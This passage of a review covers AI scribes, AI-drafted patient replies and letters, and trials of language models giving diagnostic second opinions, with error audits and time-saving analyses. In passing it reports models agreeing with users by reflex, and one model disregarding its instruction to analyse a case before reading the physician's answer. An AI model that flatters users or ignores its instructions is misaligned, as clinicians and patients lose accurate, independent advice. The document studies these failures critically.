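1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, looking for a different type of error on 11 passes and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.
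2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared those candidates with the full transcript, under instructions to reject any that they could reasonably defend.
3. A third model, GPT-5.4, settled disagreements. In the end 618 findings survived, representing about 265 distinct errors, since several passes could find the same one.

At least one verified error appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%. Some were mistakes that a patient's record might have prevented, namely invented names, sexes and dates. Without them the figure is 24.8%. The largest groups were these:

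| Type of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The clinician suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice |
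| Invented date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became a calendar date |
| Patient's account written as an examination | 42 | 10 | A telephone call produced a physical examination of a rash |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing still to be booked appeared as performed |

In the call about the rash, the clinician said that she would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. An examination recorded in error is dangerous because a later reader will treat it as something a clinician saw. In another consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately corrected herself and chose an arm brace. Two of the products recorded the splint as applied. All 11 findings about the splint come from that one conversation, so they show that the error can happen but not how often.

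Some errors could change treatment within hours. One patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin, which doctors give urgently for a suspected heart attack.

Errors appeared in 21.3% of one product's notes, and in 40.4% and 42.3% of the notes from the other two. The first product worked from a finished transcript and did not have to recognise speech, so the ranking is not fair.

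A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 findings drawn at random, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. Neither knew which items the models had accepted. Both also judged all 13 candidates they saw that the models had rejected to be genuine. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians asked to check a reported error may tend to agree with it.

Fox lists an address at Composo, and the authors build commercial tools for evaluating AI, so they have an interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. They used none of their commercial products in the audit and published their prompts, verdicts and findings. But they withheld the notes and the names of the scribes, so others cannot reproduce the results for a particular scribe.

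The audit also had no clinician-written notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that reported hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. If those figures are right, the scribe's rate was only 11 percentage points higher than the physicians'.

### One set of notes, several error rates

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the result depended on the reviewer. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again, using the same evidence and settings but different instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a candidate if that was at all defensible. The lenient one was to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor.

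| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to break ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

A strict panel found errors in 28% of notes, while a lenient review, which accepted possible errors more readily, found them in 97% of the same notes from the same products. A vendor that advertised the first figure would therefore look far safer than one that advertised the second, even if their products were equally accurate. The lenient review kept every error the panel had confirmed and added 889 more. Some of the difference came from text under the wrong heading, where the panel confirmed 4.3% of the possible errors and the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%. Someone may want a misplaced sentence moved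 even though it is not false.

Which rate is more useful depends on the hospital's purpose. A hospital worried about serious harm might prefer the strict standard, while one that wants to know how much editing its physicians face might prefer the lenient one.

Human reviewers may also miss errors. In a vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in earlier audits, which mostly used human reviewers, but 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' audit. Its strict panel often rejected an omission as unimportant. In 10 of 40 sampled rejections, the reason was that the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a physician who looks only at the medicine list might miss it.

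To be comparable, error rates must also use the same unit, as with discharge summaries. Another vendor-affiliated study found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, which can't be compared with a percentage of notes.

A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the error rate, its unit, the definition of an error and the exact review instruction. NHS England requires organisations to obtain error rates from suppliers, but Fox and colleagues found no official standard for producing them. A hospital can compare products itself by running the same consultations through each one and reviewing all the notes in the same way. Checking all 565 notes with the models cost about $530. A sample of 115 would be cheaper but too small to distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

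### When a scribe saves time

A scribe replaces writing with checking, and sometimes with repair:

minutes saved = writing time − checking time − (chance of an error × repair time)

With invented numbers, three visits might work out like this:

| Visit | Writing | Checking | Chance of an error × repair | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long first visit, careful check | 8 | 3 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 3.8 |
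| Short follow-up, careful check | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Long first visit, quick skim | 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 7.1 |

For a short follow-up visit, using an AI scribe takes a physician longer than writing the note herself, which she could do in two minutes. This may be one reason physicians don't use scribes for many visits.

Skimming appears to save the most time only because it leaves errors in place. In the last row, the chance of an error is still 0.3. The physician fixes a third of those errors, so two notes in ten go into the record wrong, and the patient or the next clinician bears the consequences. A manager who judges a scribe by minutes alone will reward the physicians who check least. A fair test would count the time spent on later corrections and sample the signed notes for errors.

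### What to check first before signing

Software can do some of the checking, but it is weakest at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues report a companion study in which models distinguished notes with added or altered content from clean ones fairly reliably, but did little better than chance when a fact was missing. The method that caught the most omissions flagged 36.9% of the notes that had one, along with 6.2% of clean notes.

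The physician should therefore recall what she decided before she opens the draft. For the invented 78-year-old who fell while taking apixaban, that means her four decisions about the drug, the blood count, the head scan and the headache warning. If one is missing from the draft, she will notice. She can then read the parts where serious errors were most common:

1. **Medicines and allergies.** The draft should give apixaban at the dose they discussed. It should say "no known allergies" only if somebody asked or the record confirms it.
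2. **The examination.** Every finding should be one she made herself. After a telephone call, there should be no physical examination at all.
3. **The diagnosis.** What she told the patient about the likely cause of the fall should be there, with her reason for not ordering a scan.
4. **The plan.** The blood count should appear as ordered, not done, and the scan as considered and rejected. The headache warning should still say "at once", because the scribes in the audit sometimes turned an urgent warning into routine follow-up.
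5. **Name, sex and dates.** If the patient said she fell "last week", an exact date in the draft needs a source.

If the clinician can't remember whether something happened, she should check the transcript or ask the patient. If neither settles it, she should delete the sentence or record that she is unsure.

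## Drafting replies to patients and administrative letters

A physician may have to reply to a patient she has not seen for months, so she has only the message and the record to rely on, unlike when she writes a visit note. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that patients sent 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020. Office visits also rose, so the messages seem to add to physicians' work rather than replace appointments.

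### From message to draft

In 2023, the University of California San Diego was among the first health systems to put model-written drafts in physicians' inboxes. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Patients write to the clinic through its portal, a website or app. If a message concerns a refill, a test result, paperwork or a general question, GPT-4 drafts a reply, usually within a minute. The physician sees the message and the draft together. She can choose "Start with Draft" and send the draft unchanged or edit it, or choose "Start Blank Reply" and ignore it.

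A reply that starts from a draft carries a line stating that the physician "reviewed and edited" it. The software adds this line by default, so it is no evidence that she changed anything. (California requires a notice only when no provider has reviewed the message.)

The model often has access to little of the patient's record. At Ohio State University, it had access to a patient's medicines but not the clinic notes, according to *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), a review of 201 drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that another hospital made some drafts more useful by giving the model the assessment and plan from the patient's last visit.

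A draft that looks friendly and clerical can still contain a treatment decision. One San Diego patient wrote that the pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose of a drug in stock, and the draft read, "I can write a new prescription for that dosage." The physician kept the pleasantries but replaced the offer, warning that the dose was fairly high and asking about side effects. In another case, the draft mentioned a possible x-ray for elbow pain. The physician kept only the first sentence and explained that an x-ray was unlikely to show much unless the patient had injured the elbow.

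### Why faster replies may not shorten the day

In the early pilots, clinicians felt less burdened but saved little time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024) reports that clinicians at Stanford used 20% of drafts over five weeks. They reported less exhaustion and a lower task load, but reading messages and writing replies took as long as before.

In San Diego, researchers randomly assigned 52 physician volunteers to get LLM drafts of replies to patients either immediately or three weeks later, and tracked 70 colleagues who got none. Across 10,679 replies, drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%, but did not significantly change writing time. Physicians presumably read for longer because they had to read the draft as well as the patient's message.

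Use was higher in some later deployments, but the drafts still saved only seconds. The table draws on four sources. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) and NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* cover New York, and *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers a Dutch-language hospital. Wang and Wang (2026) summarise a longer pilot in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*.

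| Deployment | Drafts used | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 75 health professionals | 19.4% | Median of 331 seconds with a draft, 355 without |
| Longer pilot | 38% | 13 seconds saved on average: 23 for support staff, 3 for clinicians |
| Dutch-language hospital | 58% | Faster writing but slower reading, with no overall saving |

In New York, saving 24 seconds on about a fifth of drafts averages less than five seconds per draft shown. A clinician who spends five seconds looking at every draft therefore saves no time. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

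Comparing replies with and without drafts can also mislead. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, summarises a study in which replies that used drafts went out faster, but clinicians who adopted the tool took longer to reply overall and did no less after-hours work. The replies that used drafts may have been faster because clinicians used drafts mainly for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. A buyer should therefore ask how much time clinicians spent on their whole inbox before and after adopting the tool.

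Much of the remaining work is editing. According to Cheng (2026) in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, physicians spend the most time per message on those that interpret clinical information, but the most time in total on scheduling corrections, because they are so frequent. Giving the model access to the clinic's calendar might prevent many of these corrections.

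Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the editing by comparing drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages without time pressure:

share of the draft worth keeping = matching content / all content in the draft

share of the reply already written = matching content / all content in the clinician's reply

Three small models that a hospital could run itself averaged 7% and 26%. Clinicians would have to delete most of each draft and write most of the reply themselves. Training the models on what clinicians prefer improved the combined score by about a third, but from a very low base.

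These figures probably exaggerate how much a busy clinician would edit, since she might accept a draft that differs from her ideal reply. But the models were particularly weak at asking patients questions, and leaving out a question can matter more than clumsy wording. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medicine might require a change in diet. Her physician deleted that suggestion and asked whether she could be pregnant.

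In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model how to change a draft took less effort than editing it by hand, but introduced errors.

### Physicians and the planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch dangerous drafts in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

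- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and that one physician corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unchanged. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe.

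If at least 13 physicians missed an error and at most nine sent the draft untouched, then at least four edited the draft and still sent the error. An edit doesn't prove that anyone checked the medical content. Hospitals sometimes cite high editing rates as reassurance. In one deployment covered by Hu and colleagues, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, but their edits to other drafts may have fixed the tone without changing the advice.

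Because the sample was small, the miss rate for an error that 13 of 20 physicians missed has a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 85%. The patients were fictitious. Every physician also worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

An earlier study from Boston does compare the two. In *The effect of using a large language model*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had six radiation oncologists answer invented messages from cancer patients, then edit GPT-4's drafts. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the physicians judged that an unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one, a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was, or failed to convey it, rather than wrong about a medical fact.

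Physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, the model's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to what physicians wrote unaided. The drafts were less likely than physicians' own replies to tell patients to come in. When physicians used the drafts, agreement between them rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. Greater agreement helps patients when the model is right, but it also means a second physician is less likely to disagree when the model is wrong.

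Newer models probably misjudge urgency less often than GPT-4. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated drafts from two hospital-run models above those from Epic, but they still had occasional concerns about clinical recommendations.

### A polite draft that misses an emergency

Suppose the invented 78-year-old who fell while taking apixaban writes to her physician ten days after the visit. She thanks the physician, asks for more apixaban, and mentions that she has had a headache since Saturday. Her daughter says she has been "muddling her words". She would like to know whether she can take ibuprofen. The model drafts this reply:

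> Thank you for your message. I'm sorry to hear about your headache. Please avoid ibuprofen, because it can cause bleeding when you take it with apixaban. Acetaminophen is a safer choice. Rest, drink plenty of water, and make an appointment if the headache hasn't gone away within a week. I will renew your apixaban today.

The advice on ibuprofen is correct, which makes the rest look trustworthy. But a headache and confused speech after a fall could mean bleeding around the brain in someone on a blood thinner, so she needs emergency care today.

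A physician who begins with the draft will probably check the drug advice, find it sound and perhaps shorten the text. This order makes the danger easier to see:

1. **Read the patient's message before the draft.** List each new symptom and decide how soon somebody must see the patient. Here the symptoms are the headache and the muddled words, and the answer is now.
2. **Look for anything in the record that makes those symptoms more dangerous.** The last note mentions the fall, the apixaban and the instruction to come back at once if she got a headache.
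3. **Find the draft's instruction about what to do and when.** "Within a week" contradicts the physician's own answer.
4. **Compare the list of symptoms with the draft.** The muddled words are missing altogether.
5. **Check every promise made in the physician's name.** The draft promises to renew a blood thinner for someone who may be bleeding. The emergency team should decide about her next dose.

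The physician should discard this draft and telephone the patient, who may not open a portal message for hours. If nobody answers, the clinic should try her daughter or send an ambulance. No trial has shown that physicians catch more errors when they read the patient's message before the draft. The recommendation to do so is based on where the drafts failed in Boston and in Biro's simulation, and it requires the software to hide the draft until the physician has read the message.

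### What patients make of the replies

Patients often like drafted replies. In one study covered by Hu and colleagues, 1,455 people from a patient advisory committee read replies to three invented messages. They preferred the model's replies, which physicians had lightly edited, to physicians' own replies, even when the topic was serious. Telling them about the AI reduced their satisfaction slightly. In a much smaller study, volunteers rated replies labelled as human more empathetic than those labelled as a chatbot's.

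Long drafts may be a problem for some patients. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) reports that primary care physicians rated the model's drafts as more empathetic than their colleagues' replies, but the drafts were longer and harder to read. Patients' approval is also weak evidence of safety, since the 78-year-old might well give the draft above the highest rating.

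### Letters to insurers, referrals and billing codes

Many insurers will pay for certain drugs and scans only after approving them, a requirement called prior authorisation. A model can collect the diagnosis, earlier treatments and test results from the record, match them to the insurer's criteria, and draft the request or an appeal against a refusal. In 2023, *Black Box Warning* proposed that models are suitable for writing such letters if the user supplies accurate information, because the letters have a predictable form. One clinician interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* wanted to "fight the insurance companies' AIs with our AI". Another wanted help with appeals but expected to proofread them.

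Such a letter can determine whether a patient gets treatment. Suppose the 78-year-old needs a repeat scan of the nodule in her lung. If the draft mentions the nodule but omits the radiologist's recommendation, the insurer may refuse to pay and she may go without the scan, although no clinician decided against it. A draft can also add a false claim, such as that she has already tried a cheaper drug. The insurer may then approve the request because of that claim, and a later physician who reads the letter may rule out a drug that would have worked.

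Referral letters can also affect patients' care, because specialists' clinics use them to decide which patients to see first. Earlier studies of LLM-drafted referrals and other clinical documents found hallucinations, omissions and occasionally harmful recommendations, according to *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*.

A German trial of a related task had better results. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 eye clinicians in Freiburg. A model trained on 80,000 of the hospital's records suggested conclusions for discharge letters. Clinicians who used it wrote faster, and senior physicians did not ask for significantly more corrections. However, as in several scribe studies, the clinicians chose whether to use the tool.

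For billing, software reads the note and proposes standard codes for the diagnoses and procedures, which a clinician or professional coder accepts or changes. A vendor's single accuracy figure can combine two kinds of error, wrong codes and missing ones. A missing code costs the clinic money, while a wrong one, such as a suspected blood clot coded as confirmed, can put a disease the patient never had into her record and on her insurance claim.

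The evidence on coding tools is thin. Wang and Wang report that the tools saved effort, but that the benefit varied with the specialty, the workflow and the user. In a related task, checking records for hospital quality reports, a model agreed with human reviewers 90% of the time, and four of the ten disagreements came from human mistakes. That result can't be assumed to hold for billing, which has different rules. A hospital could have its coders code a sample of visits without seeing the software's suggestions, then count both kinds of error.

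Before signing a drafted letter, the clinician should first identify what its reader has to decide. If the letter asks an insurer to approve a repeat scan, she would list the insurer's criteria and find the evidence for each in the patient's record, and only then read the draft to check that it includes all of that evidence.

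## Asking the model for a second opinion on a case

A physician asks the model for a second opinion when she is unsure what is wrong with a patient or what to do next. She describes the case, the model returns possible diagnoses and suggestions for tests or treatment, and she keeps or changes her plan.

The clinician's main choice is whether to settle on her own view before reading the model's. Reading the model's answer first may bring up an illness she would have missed, but it may also anchor her, so that she judges everything afterwards against that first suggestion. Settling on a view first protects her independence, but she may then defend a wrong diagnosis because it is hers.

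Suppose the invented 78-year-old comes back two months after her fall, tired and short of breath, and her physician suspects heart failure. If the physician types "I think this is heart failure, do you agree?", she invites agreement, because models tend to side with their users. She could instead write "heart failure" on paper, give the model only the facts, including the apixaban, and ask what might explain them. If the answer includes anaemia from slow bleeding, the physician has a reason to check the blood count that she might otherwise have missed.

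### Two trials of ordinary ChatGPT

Researchers have mostly tested second opinions with vignettes, written patient cases that clinicians work through away from real care. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The cases came from real patients but had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

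Physicians could earn 19 points per case:

- 3 for naming plausible diagnoses
- 12 for the findings that supported or opposed each one
- 2 for the final diagnosis
- 2 for the next steps.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

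GPT-4's 92% mostly reflects how thoroughly it listed possibilities and evidence, which accounts for 15 of the 19 points, rather than the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. The score comes from only three attempts at each of six cases, so the model's 16-point lead over physicians without it could plausibly be as small as 2 points or as large as 30. But physicians who had access to GPT-4 clearly got little from it.

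Nobody knows why. Goh and colleagues had refined their own request to the model in advance, while 14 of the 50 physicians had used such a model at most once. Physicians may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

The group's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested physicians on what to do for a patient rather than on diagnosis. Such decisions often have no single right answer. For example, a patient with a 2 cm lung nodule might need an immediate biopsy if they are unlikely to return for follow-up, but only repeat scans if they have a short time to live. The researchers gave 92 physicians five cases and revealed the facts in stages.

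Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Part of the physicians' gain came from writing longer answers, which earned more points. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7.

The scoring also did not deduct points for wrong answers. In a separate rating of harm, 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 could have caused severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it. The model therefore helped physicians think of more good actions but did not noticeably reduce dangerous ones.

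### Building the second opinion into the software

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the diagnostic cases and scoring from 2024 but wrote detailed standing instructions for GPT-4, without modifying the model itself. The model had to analyse the case independently, then produce a table that combined its diagnoses with the clinician's, marked where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. The clinician could then argue with the model.

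The trial analysed 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. One group of 27 pasted the case into the tool and read the model's answer before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using their usual references, then pasted the case and their answer into the tool and decided whether to revise their answer.

Physicians averaged 75% with references alone, 82% when the model gave its opinion after they gave theirs, and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The model alone averaged 87% over 30 answers, though the study's abstract gives 90%, which matches the median. Neither the 3-point difference between the two orders nor the model's small lead over assisted physicians was statistically significant. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference between the orders, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

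The final diagnosis and next steps matter most to a patient. Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on these than those who saw it second, although the true difference could be as small as 1 point. Among physicians who answered before seeing the model's opinion, the opinion raised this part of the score in 52 cases, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in 83. The score rose from zero to full marks in eight cases and fell by more than one point in only one.

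These results seem to favour reading the model's opinion first, but the comparison is flawed. The model was supposed to ignore the physician's answer until it had finished its own analysis, and it often failed to. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. The model's "independent" list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's answer, compared with 3% when it had not.

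A physician who pastes in her own diagnosis may therefore get much of it back and mistake the repetition for confirmation. This could also explain why the model helped less when it came second, since its answers would have added less that was new. The trial did not test having the physician record her view where the model cannot read it, which avoids both kinds of anchoring. Software could do this by sending the model only the case, then asking it to compare the two opinions in a separate request.

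The trial also can't show how much of the improvement over 2024 came from the new design. Only 6 of the 70 physicians had never used generative AI, and a facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the whole case, which some physicians in 2024 may not have done. The 75% for references alone came from the first answers of the 43 physicians who saw the model's opinion second, so part of their gain may come from looking at the case again.

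The tool omitted the comparison table in 10% of the cases where it gave its opinion second, and it produced different diagnoses from the same text for different physicians. In one case, it labeled a recorded temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) a fever, although that is below the usual threshold. When the physician objected, its reply thanked her and agreed. Despite these faults, at least 95% of physicians in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work.

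### Training, or more room to improve?

A trial in Pakistan found a far larger benefit. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians using GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those using conventional resources. Both groups spent about the same time per case. All 58 physicians who completed the trial had first taken 20 hours of training in using AI tools and recognising their mistakes, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial.

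Training may well explain part of the contrast with 2024. A trained physician is more likely to give the model the whole case, ask for evidence against its first diagnosis and take an unwelcome suggestion seriously. But the trial cannot show how much training adds, because both groups were trained and only access to the model was randomly assigned. It measures the effect of access among trained physicians. Measuring the effect of training would also have required a group of untrained physicians using the model.

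The Pakistani physicians also had more room to improve, since they scored 42.6% without the model and the Americans in 2024 scored 74%. One way to allow for this is to ask how much of the distance between unaided physicians and the model the assisted physicians covered:

share of the gap closed = (score with model − score without) / (score of model alone − score without)

| Trial | Without model | With model | Model alone | Share of gap closed |
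|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Second trial by the same group, treatment and tests | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Everett and colleagues, model second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Pakistan, trained physicians | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | about 71% |

The shares are rough, because the first row uses medians and the others averages, and each model's score is based on few answers. Still, the 2024 result is the exception. In the later trials, physicians gained more than half of the improvement available from the model. One of those trials used special software, another trained the physicians, and the trial on treatment did neither. In the treatment trial, physicians with GPT-4 did almost as well as GPT-4 alone, so their low scores don't necessarily mean that the assistance failed.

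A share above 100% would mean that physicians and the model together did better than the model alone, which is what human authorisation ought to achieve. No trial in the table had a share that high. Physicians outperformed the model in 31% of the Pakistani cases. These cases involved warning signs and circumstances that the model seems to have missed. If physicians could tell which cases those were, they could follow the model in the rest and do better than it overall. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a later trial that tested this judgement by planting errors in the model's advice.

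Gains are also large when the person asking is unfamiliar with the subject. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of students' leading diagnoses were correct with a model, compared with 32.4% without one. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then tried again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 59% to 83% among senior physicians and from 42% to 69% among less experienced ones. An average across all these trials would mean little, because the benefit depends heavily on how much the clinician already knows and how much better the model is.

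### A stronger model and real emergency records

The models in these trials are old. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o with several stronger generations, beginning with reasoning models, the kind that write out intermediate steps. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, of a physician, published in *Science*, tested an early one called o1. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), gives its scores on the cases from the first two trials:

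| Median score | Physicians with references | Physicians with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Treatment and tests | 34% | 41% | 42% | 86% |

A stronger model had little room to improve on GPT-4 in diagnosis, so the problem there was getting physicians to use what GPT-4 already offered. GPT-4's own performance limited its help with treatment, and a better model might help physicians far more than the 2025 trial suggests. However, nobody in this comparison used o1-preview as an assistant, so we don't know how much its 86% score would improve physicians' treatment plans.

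The size of the model's lead on treatment is also disputed. In a posted letter, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the critic allenlimd argues that the gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians". The scoring rewards each good suggestion and never deducts points for a bad one, so a model that lists everything has an advantage over a physician who writes down only what she would do.

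The more informative part of the study used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Two senior physicians and the model each read the text available at three points: the patient's arrival, the first examination by an emergency physician, and admission to the hospital. They listed the likely diagnoses, and two other physicians rated the lists without knowing who had written them.

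According to Epocrates, the model's list on arrival included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it for 67.1% of patients, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two physicians. That is nine more patients than the better physician. The lead narrowed as more information became available. In the preprint, which covered 79 cases, the model's lead over the better physician fell from 11 percentage points on arrival to 4 on admission.

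This result answers the objection that models do well only on textbook cases, but it does not show that a model can run an emergency department. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to produce a second opinion, "not real-time decision-making or patient management". When a patient arrives, staff mostly need to know how urgently to treat her and where to send her, and a list with the right diagnosis in fourth place may not help with either.

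Another study published in April 2026, by researchers at Mass General Brigham, found that models usually named the right final diagnosis but failed to produce an adequate list of possibilities more than 80% of the time. The researchers tested 21 models on 29 standard cases during 2025, and medical students marked the answers against a reference manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The two studies used different cases and asked for different things, which may be why their results appear to conflict. A list can contain the right diagnosis, which earned credit in the first study, and still omit several others that a careful physician should rule out.

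In the Mass General Brigham test, a model that produced a poor early list of possible diagnoses still received the later test results and could correct its answer. A real patient may never have the right tests. If nobody thinks of anaemia when the 78-year-old says she is tired, nobody orders the blood count that would reveal it.

### What a written case leaves out

Before a vignette begins, a clinician has already done much of the diagnostic work by questioning the patient, examining them and choosing which findings to include. The 78-year-old's vignette might include "black stools for two weeks", which points almost directly to a bleed. In the clinic, she might not mention the stools unless the physician asks.

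In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), physicians had to gather information from the patient themselves. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients, who answered only what they were asked. In roughly half, an assistant using GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses at the end of each consultation. These included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it.

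The benefit was less certain for the physician's first choice, which was right 57% of the time with the assistant and 48% without, a difference that could be chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56% of consultations if they could see it and 39% if they could not. That difference could also be chance, but it is in the direction expected from automation bias. The researchers, one of whom works for the assistant's maker, chose difficult cases and barred unassisted physicians from using references. Both choices probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in an ordinary clinic.

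A virtual patient still cannot be physically examined. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, a senior author of the *Science* study, says that he hears "the hesitation in their voices" when he talks to patients, and that he also calls other people and investigates. He thinks models are good at combining information that a physician has collected but poor at these other parts of diagnosis. He sees their most obvious use as an early warning when a physician may be heading in the wrong direction, which the physician would not have to request.

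Physicians in the American trials also had more time to think than they would in a clinic. They spent roughly 9 to 13 minutes on the reasoning alone, with no patient present and no interruptions. A clinician who has 15 minutes for the entire visit will probably ask for a second opinion only when she already has doubts. She would then not ask about the cases where she is confident but wrong, which are the ones where another view would help her most.

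A wrong answer in a vignette harms no patient, and the physician does not have to explain a needless biopsy or see the patient again when the treatment fails. Only trials with real patients can show whether a better list of diagnoses leads to better care.

### What the model's plan would cost

An unnecessary test costs nothing in a vignette. A study in *NEJM AI*, led by Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel, used real cases to estimate the cost of the plans that models write. The researchers took notes from 200 outpatient and emergency visits, gave models the information about each patient, and compared the models' plans with those the treating physicians had recorded. They priced every test and referral at the 2026 rates of Medicare, the American public insurance for older people.

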